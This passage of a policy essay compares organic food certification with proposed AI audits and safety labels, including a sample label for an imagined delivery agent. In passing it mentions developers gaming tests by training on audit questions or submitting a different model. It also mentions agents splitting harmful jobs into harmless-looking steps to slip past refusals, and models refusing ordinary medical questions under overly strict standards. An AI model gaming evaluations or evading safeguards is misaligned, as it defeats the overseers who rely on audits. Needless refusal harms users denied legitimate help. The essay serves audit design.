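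OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

| Inspector | What the inspector can examine | What the business can keep from the public |
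|---|---|---|
| Organic certifier | Fields, buildings and records | Confidential business details, but not certificates or laboratory results |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Anything not already public |
| METR under Anthropic's October terms | Roughly what an employee can see | Categories fixed in advance |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Confidential information, with possible delays |

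Some critics think these arrangements are too weak to count as oversight. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that financial auditors face much stricter rules about personal relationships.

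METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the companies it reviews to criticise them. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey it relied on was too small. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

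Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A farm that turns away its inspector cannot keep its organic certification. If Anthropic ended METR's access, it would break a public commitment but could still sell the same models and call them safe. Bank examiners, Anthropic's chosen comparison, have legal authority.

### What software makes easier

Organic inspectors don't see everything, and like AI auditors they depend heavily on paperwork. METR used mostly similar methods when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025. Its non-public evidence consisted of internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with important employees.

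Software is also easier to inspect than a field in some ways, because a computer can keep a complete record of what an agent did. A certifier who suspects in 2026 that a farmer sprayed in 2023 can no longer test the crop, and any residue in the soil may have disappeared. CAISI, by contrast, built a tool to search old test transcripts for cheating, so it could find misconduct that nobody had noticed during the tests. It can search the same transcripts again when it has a better tool.

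Evaluators can also run exact copies of a model as often as they can afford, changing one thing at a time. AISI gave three OpenAI models the same kind of simulated test and compared their behaviour. It could repeat the test with the safeguards on to measure their effect. Nobody can grow a crop twice under identical conditions, once with herbicide and once without. Results for one copy of a model also apply to every identical copy in the same setting, whereas a clean inspection of one farm isn't evidence about the farm next door. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and expert evaluators matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face has an interest in the subject because it is in talks with Anthropic about working as an evaluator.

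Auditors can prove some things about the software around a model through formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists research on using language models to make formal verification practical on a much larger scale. Engineers might use it to show that an agent's surrounding software never lets it open a certain folder, whatever the model outputs. It would not show that the model gives good advice, because nobody has written a precise specification of good advice.

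These advantages depend on what the developer keeps and shares. CAISI could go back to its old transcripts because it had run the tests and stored the results itself. An outside auditor investigating how a model treated real customers last year would need the developer's logs, permission to read private conversations and a working copy of the model, which the developer may have since retired.

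## What could an AI label truthfully certify?

The USDA organic label certifies how a farmer grew a crop, not how eating it affects people's health. Similarly, nobody could truthfully certify that an AI model is safe in every use, but an auditor could certify that a developer followed a stated procedure, that one version of a model passed one test, or that the developer kept certain data out of training. An auditor could also state how thorough its review was. Each of these kinds of certificate exists or has been proposed, and each can be accurate and still mislead a customer.

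### The developer followed its procedures

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers the management system a company uses to run its AI work. An auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and kept the records its own procedures require. The certificate applies to the organisation, not to any particular model. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten AI governance instruments and rated this one strong on independent checking and on covering a system's whole life. They also found that it required no evidence about a system's real effects and gave the market no usable signal. They point out that a company could meet every requirement and still sell a product of no measurable benefit to anyone.

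"This developer followed its published safety framework" is a more useful claim, because customers can read the framework. Illinois already requires large developers to have an audit of roughly this kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how a thorough auditor would compare release checklists and decision records with the written policy, ask staff in different jobs how decisions are really made, and rerun a sample of the company's own tests. The auditor might then be able to say that it had "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". A release gate is a condition a model must meet before launch.

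Such a certificate can be true even if the framework doesn't mention teenagers and the model gives them terrible advice. The audit may also have covered only the company's best-known product, which Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". AI companies run many systems, including previews for business partners, versions built for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

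Cihon and colleagues add that rules can become outdated. If a standard required developers to use a particular dataset because it represented different groups of people well, it would hold them back once a better dataset appeared. They suggest that AI certificates should concentrate on things that go out of date slowly, such as ethics training for developers. This would keep the standard current but move the certificate further from what customers care about.

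Cihon and colleagues cite some evidence that process certificates do good, from studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. Certified firms were more likely to have the practices the standard requires, and firms with those practices had better environmental records. These are correlations, and cleaner firms may have been more eager to apply.

### One version passed one test

A claim about a test result describes the product itself, so it comes closer to what buyers want to know. It has to be narrow to be honest. It should name the version, the test, the date and the pass mark, and the auditor should set the pass mark before seeing any results.

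The auditor also has to make sure the developer hasn't trained the model on the test. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep or train on an auditor's questions. They also suggest hiding marker text among the questions, so the auditor can check later whether a model has learned it. The developer could also submit one model and sell another. Auditors could reduce this risk by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of both.

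In July 2026 the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a voluntary programme that tests AI models on data their developers have not seen, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. A good score would therefore not help a parent judge a talking toy, but withholding the test data from developers would work just as well for safety tests.

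A test result can go out of date without any change to the model. The company might give an agent access to email, relax a filter, or send some requests to a cheaper model. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". The label would still show the right model and score, but customers would be using a system that nobody had tested. A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may carry it out when an agent splits the job into many harmless-looking steps.

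Developers can also choose which results to advertise. If a company takes eight tests and prints only its best result, the label is accurate but misleading. A label scheme would therefore need to fix the list of tests in advance. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims "rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected. This is slightly overstated, since Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and government institutes publish results too. But a developer that wants a label today would still choose its own tester.

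### Certain data stayed out of training

The closest AI equivalent to "grown without synthetic fertiliser" is a claim that a developer did not train on a certain kind of data. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit, certifies companies that train generative models only on material they have the right to use.

Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* allows training data that the developer owns, uses under a contract with the rights holder, uses under a suitable open licence, or takes from the public domain. The same rule applies to any outside model the developer builds on and to any model that generated its synthetic training data. The developer must also have a robust process for checking who holds the rights and record which data went into each training run. A December 2025 list of certified companies and models has 13 entries, most of them in music and audio.

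This is a clear standard, but the checking is lighter than in organic certification, where the certifier visits the farm. Fairly Trained reviews a written submission from the company, may ask questions, and reconsiders the certificate every year. The largest companies pay $500 to apply and $6,000 a year. That would not pay for much of an investigation into a large training set, and the published process doesn't describe one. According to *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?*, Fairly Trained expects developers to report any later change to their data that means they no longer qualify, and then withdraws the certificate.

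Even with honest records, the name "Fairly Trained" suggests more than the certificate covers. A licence from a record label counts as consent, so a certified model could have trained on a musician's songs without anyone asking the musician. Fairly Trained acknowledges that people disagree about this. It argues that companies that license their data deserve credit compared with those that take it from the internet and claim fair use, and that payment and recognition tend to follow once developers have to ask someone for permission. This is a fair defence of the standard, but it would better support a label that said "licensed data only".

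The scope of a certificate can also mislead. An image generator might combine three models trained on different data, and *Updating our individual model certification* explains that companies can have one of them certified separately. A customer who saw the mark on such a product could easily assume it covered all three.

Cihon and colleagues thought documentation of training data was among the most mature methods available to AI certifiers, so exclusion claims may be the easiest to check. But leaving certain texts out of training is weak evidence about what a model can do, which limits the value of these claims for safety. An exclusion label suits buyers who care about the excluded thing for its own sake, as many musicians and organic shoppers do.

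### How closely the auditor looked

A January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how deep an audit goes. Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the auditing institute AVERI alongside the paper. At the lowest level, a small team tests one system for a few weeks and mostly takes the company's word for the rest. At the highest, several teams monitor the company continuously, with surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. The costs in the table are rough guesses from the paper, and the last column gives the paper's assessment as of January 2026.

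| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Anything the company hides on purpose | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Secret training runs, skilled fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
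| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating | Perhaps late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 had several features of AAL-2, but it covered only how fast Anthropic's research was advancing, so it was much narrower than the company-wide audit the paper describes.

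An AAL measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not safety. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are very poor. The scale is valuable to an insurer or a regulator, who will read the conclusion as well as the level. It would be dangerous on a box, because a shopper who saw "AAL-3" on one product and "AAL-1" on another would almost certainly think the first was safer.

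### A certificate for AI agents

The most ambitious commercial scheme is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the startup AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC planned to offer standards, audits and liability insurance together. Its co-founder Rune Kvist compared the idea to car crash tests, which are carried out by independent bodies rather than by carmakers such as Toyota.

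AIUC-1 combines a process claim with test results. One part of the audit covers a company's policies and controls. In the other, testers try to make the company's AI agent invent facts, leak data or misuse its tools. Certified companies must also have outsiders test for harmful outputs at least every three months, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* reports that certification usually takes four to eight weeks and that the coding assistant Cursor has been through it. AIUC reviews the standard every quarter, and a revision in January 2026 added controls for voice systems (Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026)).

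The frequent retests are a strength, but the certificate covers a particular agent with particular tools, and a buyer who doesn't ask which ones may be using a setup it doesn't cover. The marketing is also broader than the audit. BSI, the British standards body, audits the operational controls for AIUC-1, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises the certificate as a way to show that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for use in business. An auditor can check that a company has an alert system and that the agent passed several thousand tests. But whether the agent is "safe enough" depends on what might go wrong in the buyer's own business, which the auditor hasn't seen.

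AIUC is also both certifier and insurer. An accredited auditor writes the report and sends it to AIUC, which issues the certificate, according to the audit firm Sensiba. As an insurer, AIUC has a reason to be strict, because it pays when a certified agent causes damage, but also a reason to certify more agents, because each is a possible customer. Which incentive matters more will depend on the size of the claims, and serious AI failures may be too rare to show this soon. AIUC also helps fund AVERI, The Decoder reports, so the two best-known proposals for grading AI audits are not fully independent.

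### A sample label

Of these claims, a dated test result is the best basis for a safety label, as long as the label also shows how deep the audit went. The example below is for an imaginary agent, Parcel Helper, which answers questions about deliveries and can look up customers' orders.

| Item | Text of the label |
|---|---|
| Claim | Testers posing as customers tried 600 times to get another customer's personal data from Parcel Helper. They succeeded once. The pass mark was one success or none. |
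| Version | Parcel Helper 3.2, in English, with order search and email switched on and the standard data filter |
| Tests | 600 different scenarios, each run once, from November 2 to 13, 2026. ExampleCo, the developer, did not see them beforehand. |
| Meaning of the result | For attempts like these, the true success rate is probably below 0.8 per cent. |
| Not tested | Wrong answers, offensive language, use by children, break-ins to ExampleCo's servers, and anything else not listed under "Claim" |
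| Auditor | Example Audit, which chose the scenarios. ExampleCo paid a fixed fee that did not depend on the result. |
| Depth of audit | Limited. The auditor tested the working agent and relied on ExampleCo's written account of its settings. |
| Issued | November 20, 2026 |
| Expires | February 20, 2027 |
| Void if | ExampleCo changes the underlying model, the agent's instructions, its data filter, or the tools and records it can use, or learns of a similar leak and does not tell the auditor within five days |
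| Current status | A public web page shows whether the label is still valid and links to the full report. |

The pass mark allows one success in 600 attempts because that puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the true success rate at about 0.8 per cent, below the 1 per cent limit. A second success would raise the bound to about 1.05 per cent, and the agent would fail. Running each scenario only once avoids near-identical runs, but if all 600 scenarios shared a theme, the auditor would still have weaker evidence than the bound implies.

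AIUC-1 requires outside tests at least every three months, which is about how often the leading developers now replace their models. It is harder to decide which changes should void the label. Brundage and colleagues say every certificate should name the conditions it depends on and the changes that require a new review, but they admit that nobody has agreed how large a change has to be. Under the strict wording above, ExampleCo would lose its label by correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions. If the label allowed "minor" changes, ExampleCo would decide what was minor. The strict version is better for a first attempt, provided that the auditor can rerun the 600 scenarios cheaply. The scenarios would also need to be replaced from time to time, before they leaked.

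The agent could still do harm even if the label were accurate. If 10,000 people a month tried to trick it, as many as 80 might succeed without contradicting anything on the label. A company's purchasing department might read all 11 rows of the label, but most people would see only a badge on a website.

### What people infer from "organic"

People probably read more into a label than its issuer meant. Nearly half the Californians in Lynch's survey thought organic food was free of residues. In later experiments, the word "organic" changed people's guesses about qualities unrelated to farming.

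In *The "Organic" Path to Obesity?* (2010), the psychologists Jonathon Schuldt and Norbert Schwarz asked students to judge Oreo cookies described as either organic or ordinary, with the same calorie count shown for both. Students who read about the organic cookies still judged them to be lower in calories compared with other brands, and thought people could eat them more often. In a second experiment, students read about someone who wanted to lose weight but skipped her exercise. They were more forgiving if she had just chosen an organic dessert rather than an ordinary one.

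These were students making judgements on paper, and people may behave differently in a shop. But the correct number was on the page and did not prevent the mistake, so a line in small print on an AI label saying "not a general safety rating" might do no better.

### What people infer from AI labels

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues tested the existing Swiss Digital Trust Label on 302 people chosen to match the Swiss population by age and sex. To earn the label, a company must meet 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. For example, it must encrypt data in transit and keep the service running.

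Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated both from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated the same systems again, assuming the systems had earned it.

| Average rating | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49 | 58 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 53 | 61 |
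| Trust, low stakes | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 72 | 76 |

Trust rose in every scenario, including medical diagnosis, although the label doesn't state how often a diagnosis is right. Encryption is a good reason to trust a system with medical records, but it doesn't show that the system's diagnoses are accurate. Some of the 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed separately said that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust", and one wanted to know whether an AI was right 99 per cent of the time or 80 per cent.

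The increases are modest, and the method may exaggerate them. Participants answered the same question before and after seeing a label, so they could have guessed what the researchers expected. The scenarios were imaginary, and the label's owner partly funded the survey, though it had no role in the design or analysis. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) cites two other experiments, one in which AI labels increased trust and one that found no evidence that they did. One proposed explanation for the difference is that labels matter most for systems people already trust moderately, and do little for those they trust completely or not at all.

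If labels don't change trust, careless ones do less harm, but careful developers also gain less from earning them.

### Do better wording and grades help?

Scharowski and colleagues also asked their 12 interviewees whether each heading on the label meant what they had expected. Eleven said "security" did, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction". The sample is too small for the exact numbers to mean much, but the wide gap suggests that a concrete heading misleads fewer people than a moral one. "Tested for leaks of customer data" should therefore mislead fewer people than "trusted AI". None of these studies compared a narrow AI claim with a broad one, so we don't know how many people would still read the narrow claim as "safe", though the Oreo experiment suggests that quite a few would.

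With a yes-or-no label, customers can't tell whether a product without one failed the audit or never applied. Scharowski and colleagues note that a label with grades or colours would let people compare products and could mark bad ones. But marking bad products works only if companies have to display their grades, which a voluntary scheme can't require.

Fischer and colleagues tested graded labels on 16 people, most of whom worked with AI. The labels looked like the EU's energy labels for appliances and rated two image-recognition models by colour for accuracy, robustness, speed and energy use. The participants liked the labels. One said using them was like shopping for a washing machine, and another said the label helped him decide immediately.

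Participants also misread the labels. "Robustness" meant how well a model coped with deliberately altered images, but one participant took it to mean that the model "hallucinates very little", though hallucination is a fault of chatbots. Another asked what a green rating meant for him. The overall grade was among the most frequent sources of confusion, because people could not tell how much each part counted towards it. Parents buying a toy would probably make more of these mistakes than these experienced users did.

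The labels also seem to have changed what people thought about. When Fischer and colleagues first asked what mattered in an AI system, participants talked mainly about the quality of its results. After seeing the labels, they gave as much attention to energy use as to quality. A safety label that covers data leaks could likewise make customers think about leaks and forget to ask whether the product is suitable for a child.

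An overall safety grade would therefore be a mistake. It would hide which tests were chosen and how they were weighted, and it would encourage the broad reading that a narrow claim tries to avoid. A plain count, such as "1 leak in 600 attempts", is harder to misunderstand than a colour or a letter. It would be safest to try the label first with business buyers, who can read it in full before signing a contract. On consumer products, the badge should name the one thing the auditor tested and should not use the word "safe".

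## Which organic safeguards would protect an AI label, and which would have to change?

Nine safeguards protect the word "organic" from dilution. Eight are in OFPA, and the ninth, the right to sue USDA over its rules, comes from general administrative law. Congress could copy most of them for an AI label, but it would have to rewrite the ones that failed in organic food and add rules for products that change every few months.

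| Safeguard | Route of dilution it guards against | Record in organic food | Verdict for an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved word, including implied claims | Use outside the rules | Worked for food, with gaps elsewhere | Keep, but reserve a narrow phrase |
| Board's control over exceptions | Wider exceptions | Mostly held | Keep, and extend it to definitions |
| Two-thirds votes | Wider exceptions | Held for new substances, but since 2013 has protected old ones | Change |
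| Exceptions that lapse by default | Wider exceptions | Weak since 2013 | Change |
| Accreditation that USDA can withdraw | Weaker checks | Unclear how much it deters | Keep, and add smaller penalties |
| Ban on paid advice | Weaker checks | Sound, but certifiers still depend on fees | Keep, and change who pays |
| Public certification records | Weaker checks, use outside the rules | Useful when someone looked | Keep, and include failures |
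| Right to sue the regulator | Looser standard, wider exceptions | Worked where OFPA was specific | Keep, with precise duties and deadlines |
| States' freedom to be stricter | Looser standard | Weak, because USDA must approve | Change |

### Reserving a word that everyone needs

The ban on implied organic claims is workable because a seller either has a certificate or does not. It would be much harder for Congress to reserve "safe" for certified companies, because AI companies need the word for warnings such as "not safe for children under 13" and for reporting research. Such a law would suppress some of these statements, and courts would probably object because the First Amendment gives truthful advertising some protection.

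A better law would reserve a narrow phrase, such as "certified against data leaks", and forbid anyone without the certificate from implying that they had it. Companies could still publish their own test results if they said clearly who ran the tests. An advertiser that called an AI product "safe" would have to say what it was safe from and which certificate, if any, supported the claim. The phrase "kid-safe AI" would be illegal on its own, but a toy that had passed the relevant test could be labeled "certified against sexual content in conversations with children".

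The law should also cover every product that contains AI. The gaps in the organic law go beyond cosmetics. *Organic Labeling Requirements*, by the consumer product certifier NSF, also lists textiles and dietary supplements as outside USDA's authority. AI is already in toys, phones and medical software, which different agencies regulate, so a law limited to chatbots would leave similar gaps.

### Control over exceptions

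The board's veto stops USDA from adding synthetic substances to the National List on its own, but people can still dispute whether a substance needs to be listed. Harvey complained that a USDA policy statement let food processors use hundreds of synthetic "food contact substances" that the board had never reviewed. According to the First Circuit, the statement relied on FDA's classification of these substances, and the trial court refused to strike it down.

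AI developers would have more opportunities of this kind. They could call a new product a "research preview", an update "minor", or a hazard "outside the scope of the test". An AI board would need a veto over these definitions as well as the exceptions.

The U.S. Code also lets organic farmers use any practice that OFPA does not restrict, unless the practice conflicts with the organic programme. That default is reasonable for farming, which changes slowly. But an AI system may gain a new ability between audits, so its certificate should cover only what the auditor tested.

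USDA has found it easier to weaken the board than to bypass its veto. In 2026 it left five of the 15 seats empty for about seven months. Congress could prevent such vacancies by letting members serve until their successors take over. Brundage and colleagues want a new body to oversee AI auditors, with many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They suggest that several governments could appoint and remove members. Congress might not accept members appointed by foreign governments, but it could require the official who makes the appointments to choose from shortlists drawn up by consumer groups, researchers and the other interests represented on the board.

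### Checking the auditors

It is hard to tell how much the threat of losing accreditation deters organic certifiers from breaking the rules. Many have broken them, but more might have done so without the threat.

The threat of suspension would be harder to carry out against AI auditors because there are so few of them. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised evaluators had only a few hundred full-time employees working on the most advanced AI. Officials would hesitate to suspend a leading auditor because several developers might then lose their certificates, with no other auditor free to renew them.

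Penalties smaller than loss of accreditation would be easier to use. The government could fine an auditor, bar it from one type of test, or make it pay for another firm to repeat its work. The Organic Foods Production Act requires private certifiers to provide financial security that protects the businesses they certify. Similar security from AI auditors could pay for new audits if an auditor lost its accreditation.

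The ban on paid advice is worth copying almost unchanged. An AI auditor that finds a data leak should tell the developer but not sell the repair, because it would then have to judge its own work. But OFPA's ban on any past commercial interest would exclude too many AI experts. Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company being audited. Recent employees of AI companies could still help with narrow technical tasks.

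Another proposed safeguard is to keep auditors from depending on a single client. Other professions often treat it as a warning sign when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's yearly fees. An AI auditor whose only clients were six equally large developers would get almost 17 per cent of its fees from each, so the limit for AI might have to be higher.

Public certification records help only when someone checks them. Truly Organic passed off another firm's certificate as its own, which a suspicious retailer could have discovered by asking the certifier. A public AI register should list failed tests and withdrawn certificates alongside current ones, so that a developer cannot reveal only its best results. Auditors should also keep their test records for a long time, because people with better tools may later find misconduct in them. Organic certifiers must keep theirs for 10 years,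 according to the United States Code's *National Organic Standards Board*.

Some test material has to stay secret. SB 813 has a useful rule for redactions in the yearly reports that IVOs must make to the state on their methods and funding. In the text on GovBuddy, an IVO may redact sensitive details, but it must keep the full text for five years and, as far as secrecy allows, describe and justify each redaction in any published version.

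### Lawsuits and stricter states

Harvey could sue because the Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge federal rules in court. Since lawsuits worked best where OFPA was specific, an AI statute should contain numerical limits and deadlines that a court can enforce. It should also state that buyers and competitors may sue the agency in charge, because another court might not agree with the First Circuit that a looser standard injures people who buy the product.

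States have little power to resist a looser federal organic standard. Their stricter rules take effect only if the Secretary of Agriculture approves them, so the official who loosens a national rule can also stop a state from keeping the old one. This control has a good reason, because differing state rules caused confusion before 1990. For AI, Congress could avoid that confusion by giving the national label a single meaning and letting states create stricter labels under other names without federal approval.

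States could also demand more from the AI systems they buy for schools and hospitals. Some are already experimenting. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that Connecticut created a pilot programme for IVOs in June 2026. If Congress overrode such schemes, it would remove one of the few ways a stricter standard could survive alongside a looser federal one.

### Change 1: make supporters of an exception find the votes

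In the dispute over the 2013 sunset change, USDA's *Sunset Review Renewal Process* objected that under the old rule a minority of six board members could remove a substance that organic businesses were using. *Reverse changes to organic Sunset Provision*, from the grocery cooperative PCC Community Markets, objected that six members could now keep a substance on the list. In *"Sunset" Review of the National List of Allowed and Prohibited Substances*, McEvoy (2013), who then ran the National Organic Program, told the board that farmers would need time to find an alternative and food companies would need time to change their recipes and labels.

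Besides reversing the vote, USDA restricted which motions the board could vote on. Under the notice in the Federal Register (2013), the board could no longer vote on a motion to keep a substance. It could vote on removing one only if a subcommittee had published a proposal to do so before the meeting. A subcommittee could therefore prevent a vote by making no proposal.

For an AI label, a minority of the board should be able to end an exception. Beyond Pesticides, an advocacy group, argues that people who think a synthetic substance is necessary should have to prove it. The group later said of a Senate farm bill that companies have less reason to develop alternatives if exceptions do not expire. This argument is even stronger for AI, where some exceptions will exist only because there is no good test. Suppose a standard for talking toys exempts spoken conversations because the available tests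 use only text. If the exception lapsed after two years unless 10 of 15 board members voted to renew it, toy makers would have a reason to pay for a speech test.

The change would make planning harder for companies, and six members could threaten to end a useful exception to get something unrelated. Giving companies a year to change their products after an exception lapses would address McEvoy's concern more simply than reversing the vote. Only exceptions should lapse this way, not prohibitions.

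Developers that rely on exceptions would resist the change. Agency staff might too, since USDA complained that each review under the old system had required three separate rule-making steps. Congress should put the voting rule in the statute, where an agency cannot reverse it by issuing a notice. Such a reversal would probably draw little attention outside the industry. Agri-Pulse's *Organic advocates decry new USDA substance review protocols* (2013) called USDA's change "seemingly innocuous" while reporting the objections to it.

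### Change 2: pay and assign auditors through a common pool

Auditors would have less reason to please developers if developers neither chose them nor paid them directly. Every company that wanted the label could pay into a common fund. A public body would then pick an accredited auditor at random, pay it a fixed fee from the fund, and have a second auditor repeat some of the work. The experiment in Gujarat, which combined similar measures, is good evidence that they make auditors more truthful.

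Paying for the audits is not the main difficulty. If the fund paid for 40 limited audits a year and repeated four of them, it would need $19.8 million a year at $450,000 per audit, the middle of Brundage and colleagues' rough range. Companies with a combined revenue of $50 billion could cover that with a levy of about 0.04 per cent of revenue.

Finding suitable auditors would be harder. A lottery might send an expert on data leaks to examine a model whose main danger is helping people make biological weapons. The public body would need a separate list for each speciality, and some lists might have only two or three names.

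Developers would resist showing their internal systems to an auditor they had not chosen and who might examine a competitor next. They could reasonably ask for the right to reject one auditor without giving a reason. Established auditors might resist too, because they could no longer choose their clients.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including insurers, business customers and an industry-run levy. They do not recommend any one of them because the evidence is thin, but they call for progress by the end of 2026. Insurers would have the same mixed incentives as AIUC, which insures the agents it certifies. A levy would probably be the quickest to set up, but developers could influence who ran it.

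### Change 3: tie the label to a model version

An organic certificate covers all or part of a farm or business, but an AI certificate should cover one version of a product with particular settings. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which a certificate automatically drops to a lower level when something important changes. They compare this with aviation, where an organisation must seek an amended certificate if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements. Outsiders can help detect unannounced changes by using existing tools that check whether the model behind an online service has changed.

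A developer that released four versions a year and bought a limited audit for each would pay $1.2 million to $2.4 million. Repeating only the tests for each version and doing a full audit once a year would cost less.

The rule could also make products less secure. A developer that finds a way to break into its own agent should fix the flaw the same day, but it might wait if the fix would cancel its certificate. OFPA allows exemptions from some organic rules when a farm is subject to a government emergency pest treatment. An AI label could similarly let a developer keep its certificate for 14 days after an urgent fix while the auditor repeats the tests.

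Developers that update their products often would resist this change the most. Small developers would have a fair complaint, since repeat tests would take a larger share of their income. The agency in charge could reduce the burden by defining which updates are too small to require a new test. Brundage and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already has criteria for "similarly safe" models, which could be a starting point.

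### What would make Congress hesitate?

A later Congress can repeal any statutory safeguard with an ordinary law, even one that requires a two-thirds vote of the board, and Congress has often changed OFPA in spending laws. In 2000 it exempted wine from the ban on adding sulphites to organic products. In April 2003, the wartime spending law that repealed the organic feed rider also ordered USDA to let wild seafood qualify as organic, although it does not come from certified farms. Both chambers have rules against making policy in spending bills but can waive them.

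Congress can still make a later repeal politically difficult. The feed rider angered farmers who were already paying for organic feed, and Congress soon repealed it. The 2005 amendment, which the industry's main trade association wanted, survived. A label is therefore safest when many of its users have paid to meet a strict standard and would lose money if competitors could qualify more cheaply. If only three or four AI developers held certificates, they might all prefer a looser standard.

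Contracts would also provide some protection. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe how SOC 2, a voluntary standard for auditing data security, spread because business customers began demanding it from suppliers. If hospitals and insurers wrote a dated standard such as "the 2027 leak test" into their contracts, suppliers would still have to meet it even after Congress loosened the official version. The label should also show the year, so that buyers could see when the standard had changed.

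### How can people tell an update from a dilution?

The basic organic rules can stay the same for decades, but an AI standard that never changed would soon be useless, because developers would train models to pass the old tests and new dangers would appear. Frequent changes, however, would make it easier to hide a weakening of the standard. If an agency replaced a test whose questions had leaked, and the share of models that passed rose from 40 to 70 per cent, the models might have improved or the new test might be easier.

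The agency could check whether a new test is as strict as the old one by giving both to a set of old models it has kept unchanged. If eight of 20 models pass the old test and the same eight pass the new one, the tests are probably about equally strict. If 14 pass the new test, it is easier. With only 20 models, a difference of one or two would mean little. The models would also have to be older than the leak of the old test, since later ones might have trained on the answers. This method would work poorly for new dangers, because old models may not be capable enough to show them.

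The law could then make it easy to tighten the standard and difficult to loosen it.

| | To tighten | To loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Board vote | Simple majority | Two-thirds |
| Timing | 30 days' notice in an emergency | Public comment, then a 12-month delay |
| Evidence | Published reasons | Published results for the old models |
| Expiry | Emergency changes lapse after a year unless the board confirms them | Changes lapse after two years unless two-thirds of the board renew them |

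A change would count as loosening if clearly more of the old models passed the new test, if that test covered fewer hazards, or if the change made future loosening easier. The third condition would have covered the 2013 sunset notice. McEvoy told the board that the notice "clarified" how it should vote, but PCC Community Markets quotes the programme's staff as admitting, "So, yes, we changed the voting process."

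These rules could make a standard too strict. A test for dangerous medical advice might fail every model that answers ordinary questions about painkillers, and developers would then make their models refuse such questions. Cihon and colleagues call this the "waterbed effect", because pushing down one problem makes another rise. Large developers might even support an overly strict standard if smaller competitors could not afford to meet it. Emergency changes should therefore expire unless the board confirms them.

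Brundage and colleagues recommend lasting goals with methods that can change. Congress could set a limit, for example that no more than 1 in 100 attempts to extract another customer's data may succeed, and let the agency update the attempts used in testing. A change to the limit would be easy to notice, so only new tests would need the comparison with old models. SB 813 has no such protection. It requires California's agency to review its criteria regularly and revise them "as appropriate", with the same procedure for stricter and looser criteria.

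### The case against an AI label

Even a label with all these safeguards could do harm, because AI tests are immature and legislators might keep a bad test in force for years. Some early rules for advanced AI applied to models based on how much computing power developers used in the first stage of training. Brundage and colleagues point out that later training and the computing power a model uses to answer each question now matter more than they did, so the original measure is a poorer guide to what a model can do.

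Supporters of certification reply that the government does not have to write the tests. The Omidyar Network, which makes grants and investments, backed California's two auditing bills in a letter, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) Artificial intelligence* (Deb, 2026). Deb described a system in which the state would choose outcomes, such as safety and privacy, and accredited experts would check whether AI systems achieved them. This would keep immature tests out of the statute, but auditors could then compete for clients by choosing easy tests. Someone would still have to compare their methods.

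Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that developers already produce much of the evidence a certifier needs, including test results and incident records. A certifier could start with that evidence and ask for more as methods improved. This is a good answer for claims about procedure, but it is less convincing for claims about whether a product benefits its users, because they acknowledge that mature measures of benefit do not exist yet.

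The paper also recommends learning from LEED, a rating system for green buildings with four levels of certification. LEED gives partial credit, so a building can qualify without doing well on every criterion. Partial credit would be dangerous in an AI safety label, because a talking toy that held sexual conversations could still qualify if it had excellent encryption.

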